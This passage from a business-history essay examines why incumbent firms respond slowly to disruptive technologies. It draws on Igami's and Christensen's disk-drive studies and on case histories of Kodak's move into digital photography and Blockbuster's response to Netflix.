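Other economists have argued that incumbents should still move early. Etro shows in *Innovation by Leaders* that the replacement effect disappears if anyone can enter the race and the incumbent can commit to its research spending in advance. Someone will make the old product obsolete anyway, so the incumbent has no reason to protect it. Nault and Vandenbosch (2000) summarize their earlier result that an incumbent should launch sooner than it would without competitors, even at some loss, to protect its leading position.

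Delay can still be deliberate. In the model in *Disruptive Timing*, an incumbent may let a newcomer take some of the market while the new technology is immature, then switch to that technology and survive alongside the newcomer. A newcomer may also delay its own entry to make it harder for the incumbent to justify a response. While an incumbent is waiting to switch, an observer could easily mistake it for one that would never respond.

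### How much cannibalization delayed the drive makers

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured these opposing forces in the disk drive industry from 1981 to 1998. An earlier draft, Igami (2013), describes the data and method, but some estimates changed before publication. His data come from the *DISK/TREND Reports*, an annual survey that covered 178 manufacturers over 23 years. Disks shrank over this period from 14 inches to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5 inches. Only about half of the major incumbents moved to the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

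Igami focused on the change from 5.25- to 3.5-inch drives because both went into desktop computers and competed directly. He used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would substitute one size for the other. From this he calculated what each kind of firm would earn with any number of competitors. In his model, an incumbent decides each year whether to leave the industry, carry on as before or pay to adopt the new size, and a potential entrant decides whether to enter. Igami then searched for the adoption costs that best explained what the firms had done.

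Incumbents had a lower estimated cost than entrants, 1.99 against 4.60 in the model's units. This counts against the view that large, old firms are slow because change is harder for them. But an entrant could recover 4.00 of its 4.60 by leaving the industry, so Igami allows that entrants may have been better at the innovation itself. He could not calculate standard errors for these costs, so their precision is unknown.

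To see how much each force mattered, he reran the model without it. The table shows the draft's results for the gap between the shares of entrants and incumbents that had adopted the new size, averaged over the first half of the period.

| Version of the model | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All forces present | 10.32 |
| No cannibalization | 5.27 |
| No pre-emption | 16.45 |
| Equal adoption costs | 51.73 |

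In the draft, removing cannibalization roughly halved the gap, and the published paper estimates that cannibalization explains at least 57% of it. The percentages for different forces cannot be added up, because pre-emption and lower costs were also speeding the incumbents up. Some of the remaining gap may come from Igami's assumption that potential entrants must enter at once or disappear, while incumbents can wait.

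The timing of adoption shows the effect of pre-emption. In the model, an incumbent's chance of adopting the new size in a given year rose to 37% just before demand took off in 1988, then fell to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making 3.5-inch drives, and it was no longer worthwhile for another to enter. An incumbent that missed this period had good reason to stay out, so a short delay could become permanent even if the firm made no further mistakes.

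Igami also simulated a patent rule, announced in advance, under which only the first firms to adopt could ever make the new drives. Seven of the 11 incumbents adopted immediately, in 1981, so faster adoption was possible, but society as a whole gained only 0.5%. Consumers lost $18.1 billion from the weaker competition, while the industry saved $25.6 billion in adoption costs.

Igami's model assumes that managers foresee demand and production costs perfectly and correctly understand how their rivals make decisions. He shows that well-informed, profit-seeking incumbents would have delayed, and concludes that cannibalization could explain much of what researchers had attributed to organizational inertia. But because he assumed that managers were well informed, he can't tell whether the real ones were.

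To remove cannibalization, he split each incumbent into one business that sold old drives and another that developed new ones, with each ignoring the other's profits. This is also relevant to the argument about separate units at newspapers, because an ordinary subsidiary is not separated this completely. It has more independence than a department, but the parent still bears the loss when the subsidiary takes its customers.

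The real conflict may be between groups within the firm. *Internal Disagreement and Disruptive Technologies* describes an unpublished argument by Dow and Perotti that a market leader has a financial cushion that lets groups opposed to a change make it expensive, and that the firm, knowing this, does not attempt the change. From outside, this would look much like fear of cannibalization, but the people blocking the new product would be defending their own positions, possibly to the firm's detriment.

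### Christensen's explanation

Christensen (1997), in *The Innovator's Dilemma*, blamed incumbents' failures on their customers. He collected the specifications of every disk drive introduced worldwide between 1975 and 1994 and found that incumbents always led when a technology gave existing customers more of what they wanted. IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million developing a better read-write head, the part that transfers data to and from the disk. Newcomers led the moves to smaller drives, which existing customers did not want, even though these drives mostly used standard parts.

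In 1981, a typical 8-inch drive held 60 megabytes at $50 per megabyte, while a typical 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes at $200 per megabyte. Customers that made minicomputers, the mid-sized business machines of the time, had no use for the smaller drive because they wanted capacity. Makers of desktop computers wanted a compact drive for $2,000. Over the next decade, the capacity of 5.25-inch drives grew by about 50% a year, roughly twice as fast as the capacity computer users needed, so the smaller drives eventually became good enough for minicomputers too.

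Christensen's best evidence comes from Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives. Seagate's engineers had working prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive in early 1985, less than a year after Rodime, a Scottish newcomer, introduced the first one. The marketing staff showed the prototypes to existing customers such as IBM, who wanted 40 or 60 megabytes for their next desktop machines. The prototypes held 20 and cost more per megabyte. The program manager lowered his sales forecast, and the executives canceled the project because they expected more revenue from assigning the same engineers to 5.25-inch drives.

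Conner Peripherals, a new firm with $30 million from the computer maker Compaq, began shipping 3.5-inch drives in 1987. It sold $113 million worth in its first year, mostly for portable computers and small desktops. Seagate entered the market in early 1988. By 1991 it had still sold almost none of its 3.5-inch drives to makers of portables, and it shipped many of them with frames to fit the space for a 5.25-inch drive. Seagate had overcome its resource rigidity by then, but it was still selling to the same customers.

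If Christensen is right, cannibalization became a problem only because Seagate waited. In 1985, 3.5-inch drives sold for portable computers would have replaced few of Seagate's existing sales. By 1988 the new drives were good enough for desktops, so they often replaced sales of 5.25-inch drives. Christensen writes that the fear of cannibalization can become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Igami's model cannot test this because it treats both sizes as desktop products and has no separate market for portables, where the incumbents had the fewest sales to lose.

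The next change of size gives a rough test of whether fear of cannibalization holds companies back. In 1989 the newcomer Prairietek announced a 2.5-inch drive for notebook computers. Conner already supplied 3.5-inch drives to the leading notebook manufacturers, so following Prairietek was likely to cannibalize its own sales. Conner's customers wanted the smaller drive, however, and the company did not hold back for long. It announced a 2.5-inch drive in early 1990 and had 95% of the market by the end of that year. Prairietek went bankrupt in 1991. This favors Christensen, but a supporter of the pre-emption argument could point out that Conner had a visible rival and valuable customers to lose.

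The two explanations may well apply at different stages. Listening to existing customers can explain why Seagate canceled a product for people it did not yet serve, and fear of cannibalization can explain why incumbents hesitated once the old and new drives competed for the same buyers. Seagate's barrier was probably belief, the second step from forecast to response. Its engineers had built the drive, but its decision-makers did not believe it would sell.

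### Testing the theory of disruption

Christensen later applied his theory far beyond disk drives. King and Baatartogtokh, writing in MIT Sloan Management Review, identify four elements in the full theory: incumbents steadily improve their product, the improvements overshoot what customers need, the incumbents are able to respond to a simpler rival but fail to, and they flounder as a result.

King and Baatartogtokh's experts rejected overshoot most often, in 60 of the 77 cases. One expert, asked whether surgery had overshot its customers' needs before less invasive methods arrived, wondered if that would mean "too little risk of death". The experts also doubted that incumbents could respond in 30 cases, thought that incumbents had not floundered in 29, and saw no steady improvement beforehand in 24. Only seven cases passed the whole test. Christensen and his co-author had chosen these cases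 to illustrate the theory, so a random sample would probably have fitted it less well.

Predictions are a stricter test because nobody can select them for their outcome. In an early article, Christensen and Joseph Bower warned that drive makers were ignoring 1.8-inch drives just as they had ignored earlier sizes. Gary Marks, a vice president at Conner, disagreed in public, and they replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against." Early evidence supported them, as newcomers had 98% of a $130 million market for 1.8-inch drives by 1995. The largest initial use was in portable heart monitors. But 2.5- and 3.5-inch drives came to dominate the industry, and by the time King and Baatartogtokh wrote, nobody made 1.8-inch drives any more. An incumbent that had followed the advice would have invested in a format that did not last.

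A start-up made a similar mistake in a business-school case that Christensen co-wrote. It had an idea for a camera as thin as a credit card, and its managers hoped that established companies would ignore the idea because it was so disruptive. One of those companies noticed, launched a better product and drove the start-up out of the market.

Supporters of the theory can treat such failures as information about its limits. In a later review, Christensen and colleagues (2018) traced how anomalies had "shaped and refined the theory over time". Revising a theory this way is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, particularly if the definition also changes. Konno (2026) examined 149 documents on disruptive innovation and still saw a need to propose a new definition.

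An expert on disk drives whom King and Baatartogtokh interviewed said that Seagate does fit the theory, because it overlooked the 3.5-inch drive and temporarily lost its lead. But the expert also said that Seagate and other companies usually responded effectively to supposedly disruptive threats.

### How often incumbents fail, and how often they innovate

Christensen reports that of the 17 firms making disk drives in 1976, all but IBM had failed or sold their drive business by 1995. Of the 129 firms that entered the industry in those years, 109 (84%) also failed. Incumbents did only somewhat worse than newcomers.

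The number of newcomers can also make incumbents look less innovative than they are. If five incumbents and twenty newcomers each have the same chance of finding the best new product, a newcomer will find it four times in five. King and Baatartogtokh think something like this happened in at least 30% of their cases, including the rush to build websites, which incumbents joined as readily as anyone but in smaller numbers.

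Chandy and Tellis (2000), in *The Incumbent's Curse?*, tried to count innovations without starting from famous failures. They chose types of consumer durables and office products that sold more than a million units in 1994, and traced the major innovations in each back to 1850. Three experts rated how much each innovation differed from earlier technology and how much more it offered customers. Of the 53 innovations that qualified as radical, incumbents introduced 47%. Their share was 27% before the Second World War and 74% after.

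The postwar share is high, but it is 17 of only 23 innovations. It also leaves out products that never sold in large numbers, which might have come disproportionately from either incumbents or entrants. More importantly, Chandy and Tellis counted who launched each innovation first, not how many incumbents failed to launch it. If one of ten incumbents introduces a new product and the other nine ignore it, the innovation is counted as an incumbent's. A high share for incumbents as a group therefore doesn't mean that any particular incumbent is likely to innovate, and the result is compatible with Igami's finding that about half of the major drive makers never adopted the next size.

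Chandy and Tellis give the example of Hattori-Seiko, a Japanese company and leading maker of mechanical watches, which sold the first quartz watch in 1969, while a leading Swiss producer waited until late in the life of the technology. Hattori's head office had told two divisions what products it expected to need and let them compete to develop prototypes, with separate research, design and manufacturing. Chandy and Tellis suggest that such internal competition helps because some divisions have little stake in the old product. They call this part of their discussion exploratory, and they did not count the incumbents that tried the same arrangement and failed.

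## Kodak and digital photography

For most of the twentieth century, Eastman Kodak dominated amateur photography by selling cheap cameras and making its money on film. Its founder, George Eastman, estimated that "every camera is good for at least twenty spools of film". According to *Embattled Kodak enters the electronic age* (Moore, 1983), a *Fortune* article, 75% of Kodak's profits had historically come from color film and paper.

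Kodak spent heavily on digital photography between 1975, when one of its engineers invented the digital camera, and 2012, when the company went bankrupt. The usual account, that managers shelved the invention to protect film, is more or less true but leaves out this spending. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025) reconstructs those years from company records, press reports and interviews with former staff.

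### Three forecasts with three dates

Steven Sasson finished his prototype in December 1975. It weighed eight pounds and took 23 seconds to record a black-and-white picture of 10,000 pixels on a cassette tape. When colleagues asked, he guessed that a commercial product was 15 to 20 years away, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Digital, delayed*. *Missed Moments* (Moon, 2019), a history thesis that draws on Kodak's archive, reports that Sasson based his estimate on Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Most film cameras in use in the early 1980s took pictures equivalent to at least 2 million pixels, or 200 times what the prototype recorded. At one doubling every two years, closing that gap would take about 15 years, so his guess was sensible.

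By 1978, Kodak's forecasters expected digital photography to replace film in the 2000s, according to *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (2022), an earlier draft of Vinokurova and Kapoor's history. In August 1981, Sony demonstrated the Mavica, an electronic camera that stored still pictures on a floppy disk. One of Kodak's largest photofinishing retailers asked Vince Barabba, Kodak's head of market intelligence, whether to worry. According to *How Kodak Failed* (2018), Barabba studied the core technologies and how fast people might adopt them, with the chief executive's support. He concluded that digital photography could replace Kodak's film business, but that the company had about ten years to prepare. The ten-year figure is famous, but it rests on Barabba's own recollection, so it is less certain than its fame suggests.

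The three forecasts predicted the same change but gave different dates: the early 1990s in Sasson's estimate, about 1991 in Barabba's, and the 2000s in the 1978 forecast. Digital cameras first outsold film cameras in 2002, so the 1978 forecast was right 24 years in advance. But a manager in 1981 could not have known which date to plan around.

### What Kodak spent and sold

Kodak's managers expected electronics to matter and invested accordingly. For 1984 they planned to spend three-quarters of the company's money for new research projects on electronics, and they were hiring ten electrical engineers for each new chemical engineer. In 1986 Kodak built the first image sensor with more than a million pixels. In 1991 it launched a digital camera for professional photographers at $20,000 to $25,000, and it had sold 974 by 1994. Even at the top price, those sales total less than $25 million over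 four years. The Los Angeles Times' *Changing Picture at Kodak* reported that film and photographic supplies earned an operating profit of $1.6 billion in 1990 alone.

The first consumer digital camera that Kodak designed and built was the QuickTake 100, which Apple sold under its own name from 1994. *Digital, delayed* dates Kodak's first mass-market digital cameras to 2001, but they appeared several years earlier. By 2005 Kodak held more than 1,000 digital-imaging patents, and it led the US digital camera market in 2004 and 2005.

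In 1997, the year chief executive George Fisher had expected Kodak to break even on digital products, the company lost $440 million on them. Its digital photography business did not break even until 2003. Meanwhile, film kept selling. Americans bought 786 million rolls and 162 million single-use cameras in 2000, the peak year for the two combined, according to R&D World. A manager who took Barabba's study literally would have expected the crisis about a decade too early.

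Consumers were slow to adopt digital cameras partly because batteries and printers were not yet good enough. Early models could drain ten AA batteries in 70 pictures, and an inkjet printer might take ten minutes to print one large color photograph. The delay fits Gwern Branwen's account of timing. Vinokurova and Kapoor add that a healthy film business made the digital losses harder to defend. Kodak's managers compared each new venture with film, the most profitable product they had ever sold, and no digital venture was nearly as profitable.

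### Whether Kodak held back to protect film

There is good evidence that people at Kodak feared cannibalizing film sales. In an interview quoted by Moon, Sasson recalled that the marketing department told him it could sell a digital camera but wouldn't, because the camera would eat into film sales. Stephen Waybright, who worked on digital imaging at Kodak until 1997, wrote in a reader's comment on a later article that the company wanted digital products to grow only where they did not take sales from film. The fear was older than digital photography. In the 1950s, the founding director of Kodak's research laboratories disliked his staff's work on photocopiers because he thought it would help others to displace film.

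Sony is a useful comparison because it had no film business to protect. In 1981 it estimated that its electronic camera, the Mavica, would cost about $660. When the Mavica reached American shops in 1987, it cost $4,000, and Sony was by then aiming it at newspapers, which wanted to send pictures over telephone lines. Canon, which made cameras but not film, had launched an electronic model the year before at $2,595, with a color printer for another $6,500. If neither company could sell an electronic camera to ordinary families in the 1980s, fear for its film sales can't be the main reason Kodak didn't.

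The fear of cannibalizing film probably did more harm in the 1990s. By 1990 Waybright's team had a system that took digital pictures at Disney's Epcot park and a print center that could deliver prints anywhere in the continental United States the next day. He thought it could have grown into an online photo-sharing service. According to a former employee who worked on the website, when Kodak ran an online gallery between 2000 and 2005, American pharmacy chains threatened to switch to Fujifilm if Kodak promoted it hard. The pharmacies sold Kodak's film and made large profits from developing it. So even a chief executive willing to cannibalize film would have risked losing these shops and the film income they provided early.

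### Digital as an aid to film

Kodak's managers also tended to see digital technology as a way to make film more useful. Ray DeMoulin, who ran its professional products, said in 1991, "If you want the highest quality, you need film as the input". Kodak's main consumer product based on this idea was the Photo CD, launched in 1992. Customers took pictures on ordinary film, and the photo lab returned them on a compact disc that held 100 pictures at about 18 million pixels each. The Los Angeles Times noted that the system promised to raise film sales and slow the spread of electronic cameras.

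Consumers did not want Kodak's Photo CD. A disc cost $20, and a player for the television cost $350 to $500. The product suited businesses that handled many pictures, such as estate agents, but Kodak sold it to families because the consumer division was the largest and had the money to promote it. This is a clear case of routine rigidity, since Kodak funded a new technology generously and then sold it through the old business. In 1996 Kodak and four Japanese companies launched the Advanced Photo System, which added some digital features to a new film format. The companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars and expected to sell eight million cameras in 1997, but they sold fewer than half that many.

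The managers also judged digital cameras against film. In a 1982 speech that Vinokurova and Kapoor found in the archive, Walter Fallon, then chief executive, calculated that an electronic camera would need about 18.5 million sensor elements to match a frame of Kodak's 35 mm film. He may have been correct, but customers started buying digital cameras in large numbers well before the cameras reached that resolution.

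The hybrid strategy made sense in some markets. Kodak's Cineon system let film studios scan movie film, edit it on a computer and print it back to film, which prolonged a business that accounted for 10–15% of the company's film production. Photo kiosks in shops made a profit. Professional photographers also wanted more film. Kodak processed 135,000 rolls for them at the 1994 Winter Olympics, up from 15,000 in 1980.

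This way of thinking cost Kodak the most when its leaders, who knew that cameras would become digital, did not fully foresee that people would then stop printing most of their pictures. In 2005 they appointed Antonio Perez, who came from the printer maker Hewlett-Packard, as chief executive. Two years later they launched a line of inkjet printers, because ink had profit margins close to those of film. Apple introduced the iPhone the same year, and smartphones soon let people take, keep and share pictures without a separate camera or a printer. By then Kodak was paying both for the new printers and for closing film factories. It ran short of cash and filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2012.

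### Cameras that anyone could assemble

Willy Shih, who joined Kodak from Silicon Valley in 1997 and ran its digital division until 2003, thinks critics have misjudged the problem. In *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he writes that senior managers knew what was coming and constantly tracked how fast digital pictures were replacing film. He attributes the company's decline to the difference in how hard film and digital products were to make.

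To make color film, Kodak coated rolls of plastic 60 inches wide with as many as 24 layers of chemicals, at 300 feet per minute and in the dark. Only Fujifilm and the European company Agfa-Gevaert could do this well enough to compete seriously. A digital camera used general-purpose electronics. Suppliers sold the parts to anyone, and a good engineer could put them together, or a contract manufacturer would build the whole camera. With so many possible competitors, prices fell toward cost, and the market leader earned little more than the others.

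Kodak could not have kept rivals out of digital photography. Its patents covered technology in nearly every digital camera, yet dozens of companies sold such cameras. Moving into digital earlier would have brought Kodak's losses sooner without giving it control of the market.

If digital cameras had earned an operating margin of 5%, a figure used only for illustration, Kodak would have needed $32 billion in camera sales to replace the $1.6 billion that film and supplies earned in 1990. Its total revenue at the time was $19 billion. A digital camera was also a single sale, whereas Eastman had counted on selling twenty rolls of film for each camera.

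The old business was also hard to shrink. Film expires, so Kodak could not make a large batch and store it. Shih remembers when a year's sales of one type of film fell below a single production batch. Smaller batches raised the cost of each roll, and discontinuing a type of film pushed the photographers who used it toward digital cameras.

Shih has a personal interest in this explanation, as Tony Ridder did in the newspapers' case, because it excuses the division he ran. Waybright thinks Kodak had wasted its best chance before Shih arrived. Vinokurova and Kapoor reach conclusions close to Shih's, but many of the 27 people they interviewed had spent most of their careers at Kodak. Possible bias in these sources is not enough to reject Shih's account, because other companies' results fit it. Panasonic and Sony lost their advantage in televisions when sets could be assembled from standard parts,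 and smartphones later took most of the compact camera market from every company that made the cameras.

Kodak's experience also bears on whether a company should separate a new business from its existing one. Shih's division had its own staff and no film factories to defend, and it won a leading share of the market, roughly as Clark Gilbert would have predicted. However, the division's good routines could not raise camera prices.

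### Fujifilm

Fujifilm, Kodak's closest competitor, lost the same market but survived. Worldwide film sales peaked in 2001 and had fallen by more than 90% by 2010, according to PetaPixel's *Why Kodak Died and Fujifilm Thrived* (2018). Both companies saw digital photography coming, and Vinokurova and Kapoor found that they spent similar shares of their sales on research.

Fujifilm survived the decline of film mostly by using what it knew about film to make other products. Shih describes how it applied its skills in organic chemistry and high-speed coating to other complex materials, and it also expanded into pharmaceuticals and cosmetics. Its success shows that a film company could outlast film, but not that a better camera strategy would have saved Kodak, since Fujifilm did not replace its film profits with digital cameras either.

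Kodak had also diversified earlier. It launched a high-speed photocopier in 1975 and bought the drug company Sterling for $5.1 billion in 1988, hoping to turn some of the 500,000 compounds from its film research into medicines. In 1991, copiers and pharmaceuticals made up more than two-fifths of its sales. It also owned Eastman Chemical, which had earned $602 million in 1990. In the mid-1990s, a few years before film sales peaked, Kodak disposed of all three businesses to concentrate on photography.

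Fisher's reason for selling was that all these businesses needed capital and only film produced much cash. Kodak had $9.5 billion of debt in 1993, much of it from buying Sterling. It sold Sterling's parts for about $6.2 billion in total, more than it had paid (not counting interest or the money it had since invested), although the purchase has a terrible reputation. If Kodak had borrowed less, it might have kept a drug or chemical business long enough to rely on it after film declined. This is speculation, and comparing two companies cannot prove it. But the decision to sell looks more damaging than how managers handled Sasson's camera, and they made it while fully expecting digital photography to grow.

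### A correct forecast with no profitable response

Nobody could have saved Kodak's film business, because no digital product available to the company could have earned what film had earned. Kodak as a whole is closer to a company that responded badly than to one that saw the change and did nothing. It took on too much debt, sold the businesses that might have outlasted film and put its remaining money into printing.

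This changes what other companies should learn from Kodak. Listening to engineers, funding research and setting up a separate digital unit are remedies for ignoring a forecast, and Kodak did a great deal of all three. The inequality for early action multiplies the probability of the disruption by r, the share of the loss that action would avoid. For any plan to replace film with cameras, r was close to zero, so greater certainty about the forecast would not have helped. The forecast was useful mainly for deciding what to do with the film money while it lasted and when to sell. In the mid-1990s Kodak's chief executive and chief financial officer looked for a buyer for the entire company, whose shares were worth more than $26 billion in 1996, but no deal followed.

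A sale would have protected Kodak's shareholders but would not have helped Rochester, where the company employed 42,000 people in 1991. Local leaders could have used the same forecast to prepare for far fewer Kodak jobs. One commentator quoted by the University of Rochester said the community spent a good ten years in denial, while people told each other, "Don't worry, Kodak's going to come back."

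## Blockbuster and online rental

At the end of 2004, Blockbuster had about 9,000 video rental stores worldwide. Customers rented a film for a few days and paid a late fee if they kept it longer. Netflix, a California start-up, rented DVDs by mail for a monthly subscription and charged no late fees. Blockbuster went bankrupt in 2010, and the usual explanation is that John Antioco, its chief executive from 1997 to 2007, had turned down a chance to buy Netflix for $50 million.

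Accounts of that offer differ. Netflix co-founder Marc Randolph dates it to 2000, and Raconteur describes it as an offer of a 49% stake. The other co-founder, Reed Hastings, recalls offering the whole company in 2002, but Antioco disputes Hastings's account in Frankel's *Blockbuster's Famous 2002 Netflix Rebuff?*. The refusal probably mattered less than people suppose, because Blockbuster later built a similar service, which gained more subscribers in the first half of 2007 than Netflix did in the whole year.

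### What the response cost

Under Antioco, Blockbuster began renting DVDs by mail in mid-2004 and dropped late fees at company-owned US stores in early 2005. In November 2006 it combined its online and store businesses in a program called Total Access, which let online subscribers exchange a DVD at a store for a free rental.

Late fees had kept Blockbuster profitable. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from Blockbuster's *Form 10-K* for 2006, its annual report to the US securities regulator. Operating profit here excludes asset write-downs.

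| | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late fees | 617 | 87 | 76 |
| Online rental revenue | 8 | 143 | 248 |
| Operating profit | 261 | −46 | 84 |
| Interest expense | 38 | 99 | 102 |

Without late fees, Blockbuster would have made an operating loss in 2004. Customers rented more after the fees ended, but the $155 million increase in ordinary store rentals of movies made up for less than a third of the lost fees. Antioco later put the cost of ending late fees at $200 million and that of the online service at another $200 million (Gruenwedel, 2011, *Icahn, Antioco Opine on Blockbuster Fall*). The late-fee figure presumably allows for the extra business.

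Total Access was popular. Blockbuster's online subscribers grew from 1.4 million at the end of June 2006 to 2.2 million at the end of that year and about 3.6 million at the end of June 2007, according to its second-quarter results (Blockbuster, 2007). But the program cost $20 million in its first two months, mostly for extra discs and staff, and the company planned to spend $35 million on national advertising for it over the next three months. Even after counting the business they brought in, free exchanges in stores cost about $2 per subscriber per month, or about $86 million a year for 3.6 million subscribers.

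Netflix's results suggest that Blockbuster had set its price too low. Netflix made a profit of $66.9 million in 2007 and ended the year with 7.5 million subscribers, up from 6.3 million, according to Digital Commerce 360. That is about $10 per subscriber for the year, while Blockbuster was spending $24 per subscriber on free exchanges alone. Even if Blockbuster had run the rest of its online service as well as Netflix did, it would probably have lost money on each customer until it raised prices.

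### The franchisees and Carl Icahn

Franchisees, who paid to use the Blockbuster name, ran 939 of the 5,194 US stores and set their own prices. By February 2007, only about 130 of their stores had dropped late fees. Without late fees, customers keep films longer, so a store needs more copies of each new release, and many franchisees could not or would not buy them. Alan Payne, a franchisee in Texas, kept his late fees and his stock of new films. His stores became the most profitable in the chain, according to IMD's *What Netflix’s Real Origin Story Teaches Us About Conquering the AI Storm* (2025). IMD also says Antioco ordered franchisees to end the fees, but Blockbuster's annual report shows that they were free to choose.

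Antioco says he showed his board that franchisees who had dropped late fees were doing better than those who had kept them. He and Payne may both be right, since the owners who expected to benefit from dropping the fees were the most likely to drop them. *How Blockbuster, Kodak And Xerox Really Failed* (Satell, 2018) describes franchisees as wary of the whole strategy, but nearly all US franchisees had joined Total Access by February 2007. They seem to have objected mainly to losing late fees.

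Carl Icahn, an investor known for buying into companies and pressing for changes, began buying Blockbuster shares in 2004. *Icahn vs. Netflix* (Mitchell, 2012) says he did so partly because of a report by the securities analyst Michael Pachter, who thought Netflix posed little threat because Blockbuster could either buy it or crush it with its own online service. Icahn then objected to the online service's cost. He also criticized Antioco's pay and his failed attempt to buy the rival chain Hollywood Video.

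In the spring of 2005, Icahn suggested a special dividend. Antioco claimed that Icahn wanted $330 million and called the idea "tantamount to a liquidation strategy" (GlobeSt, 2005). In the Los Angeles Times' *Suspense Builds at Video Giant*, Antioco said that customer numbers were rising for the first time in several years and that dissenting directors would block necessary moves. In May, shareholders elected Icahn and two allies to the board. Antioco later wrote that hedge funds held most of the stock and "were all in for a quick pop". But shareholders also had reasons to worry about the company. Blockbuster had to renegotiate its loan terms three times that year, and its main class of shares fell from above $10 in the spring to below $4 in the last quarter.

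According to Antioco, the new directors wanted to bring back late fees and proposed selling greeting cards and books. But they did not stop him from launching Total Access a year and a half after they joined the board.

### Antioco's departure and the reversal

The final quarrel was over Antioco's own pay. He thought he had earned millions in bonuses for 2006, but Icahn thought he was overpaid and was furious to learn that Antioco's contract promised about $50 million if control of the company changed. *CEO Leaves Blockbuster, Problems Stay* (McIntyre, 2007) reported in March that Antioco was leaving after battles with Icahn over "everything from his bonus to his strategy", and he left that summer.

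Icahn wrote in 2011 that Total Access might in time have helped Blockbuster to fend off Netflix, and that he still did not know what would have happened without "the big blowup over Antioco's bonus". This complicates the idea that short-sighted investors ended the response. Icahn had complained more than any other investor about the cost of Total Access, and he came to see some merit in it only after he had helped to push out Antioco, who was running it.

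The board replaced Antioco with James Keyes, a former head of 7-Eleven, who wanted to build the business around the stores. Keyes cut advertising for Total Access and raised prices for customers who wanted unlimited free exchanges. In its third-quarter results, Blockbuster (2007) announced that it had greatly reduced the number of "unprofitable" subscribers and would no longer focus narrowly on how many online subscribers it had. The total had fallen to 3.1 million by the end of September and stayed there for the rest of the year. Keyes also bought Movielink, a film-downloading service, and tested vending machines, so he was not ignoring new technology.

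Profits improved at first. Blockbuster earned $38.1 million in the last quarter of 2007, up from $29.8 million a year earlier, though it lost $85.1 million over the full year, according to GlobeSt (2008). Keyes also had an urgent reason to save money. Blockbuster's cash fell from $394.9 million at the start of 2007 to $129.3 million at the end of September. At that rate the rest would have lasted less than five months, although the company's best months, November and December, were still to come.

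### Whether Total Access could have saved the company

*Blockbuster’s largest shareholder calls Blockbuster worst investment ever made* (Christian) quotes Icahn blaming the bankruptcy on debt, too many stores, Netflix's better business model, Redbox's rental kiosks and the spread of digital video. In an interview with Fortune (2024), Keyes also rejects the view that Netflix killed Blockbuster. Both men have reason to prefer an explanation in which the reversal matters less, but the company's accounts support them on the debt.

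Most of that debt came from a payment to shareholders. In 2004, just before separating from its parent company, Viacom, Blockbuster paid a special distribution of $5 per share, about $900 million in total. Most of it went to Viacom, which owned a large majority of the stock. Long-term debt rose from $75 million to $1.1 billion. The payment was more than twice what Antioco says his response cost, and in 2006 interest exceeded operating profit. Icahn is right that debt was a serious problem, but if Antioco's account is accurate, Icahn had wanted the company to pay out another $330 million.

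Antioco believes Blockbuster's online service would have had 10 million subscribers by 2011 if the company had kept his strategy. If each subscriber had been as profitable as a Netflix subscriber was in 2007, the service would have earned about $97 million a year, slightly less than Blockbuster's interest bill for 2006. That profit might have covered nearly all the interest, but the stores would still have needed to cover their own costs while their sales shrank.

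Streaming probably had little to do with the first years of decline. Blockbuster's *Form 10-K* for 2007 includes an estimate by Adams Media Research that rentals and subscriptions delivered over the internet brought in $39 million that year, less than half a percent of the US film rental market. Cheap DVDs had done more damage. Studios used to charge $70 to $100 for a new film on videotape, so most people rented. Many DVDs cost less than $20, and supermarkets and discount stores sold them from the day of release.

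Blockbuster had a much better new market to move into than newspapers or Kodak did. US store rentals fell by $815 million between 2006 and 2007, but rentals by mail and from vending machines grew by $625 million, about three-quarters as much. Netflix's profit was about 5% of its revenue, similar to Blockbuster's margin before interest and tax in 2004. By contrast, an online job advertisement brought in perhaps 15% of the price of a printed one, and no digital product earned Kodak what film had. In the inequality for early action, r (the share of the loss that a response could avoid) was therefore fairly high for Blockbuster.

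Streaming would still have threatened a Blockbuster that survived into the 2010s. Netflix started streaming in 2007 and could offer the service to people who already subscribed by mail. Blockbuster could have tried the same with its own subscribers, and it had already tested video-on-demand over telephone lines and fiber-optic cable. But it also had thousands of stores on leases that typically ran five to ten years. Korn Ferry's *How Blockbuster Became 'House of Cards'* quotes Barry Nalebuff, who teaches at the Yale School of Management, as saying "Blockbuster should have won." That seems plausible for a Blockbuster without the debt. Given the debt, Total Access would more likely have kept the company in business for a few more years.

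### Why investors may punish a sound response

A shareholder who plans to sell next year may still support a plan that lowers profits this year. If other investors understand that the plan will pay off later, the share price should rise as soon as the company announces it. Short-term shareholders are a problem for a good plan only if the market doubts that it will work.

Suppose a response costs 200 now and will be worth 320 if it works and nothing if it fails. Managers who give it an 80% chance expect a gain of 0.8 × 320 − 200 = 56. Investors who give it a 50% chance expect a loss of 40, so the share price falls. Early results may not settle the disagreement, because a sound response and a waste of money can both lower profits in the first year. Because shareholders can replace the board, a chief executive may lose the job before the results are clear, or give up a good plan to keep the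 job.

Mary Benner, then at the Wharton School, studied whether securities analysts, who advise investors on which stocks to buy, share these doubts about new technology. For her 2010 paper, *Securities Analysts and Incumbent Response to Radical Technological Change*, she read and coded 814 reports on Kodak and Polaroid, written by analysts at five firms from 1990 to 2001. She also coded 420 reports by two banks on four large American telephone companies from 2002 to 2005, when internet calling began to threaten their ordinary phone lines.

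In both industries, the analysts paid more attention to products that extended the old technology, and liked them better. INFORMS's *Securities Analysts’ Reports Slow Adoption of New Technology* (2010) counts 38 mentions of Kodak's Photo CD and 144 of its Advanced Photo System in analysts' reports from 1990 to 1996. Both products depended on film. The analysts never mentioned the DCS 100, Kodak's digital camera for professionals, and when they raised their rating of Kodak's shares, they consistently cited film. The telephone analysts mentioned the companies' applications to sell long-distance service over existing lines nearly 800 times, and ignored internet-calling products such as Verizon's VoiceWing.

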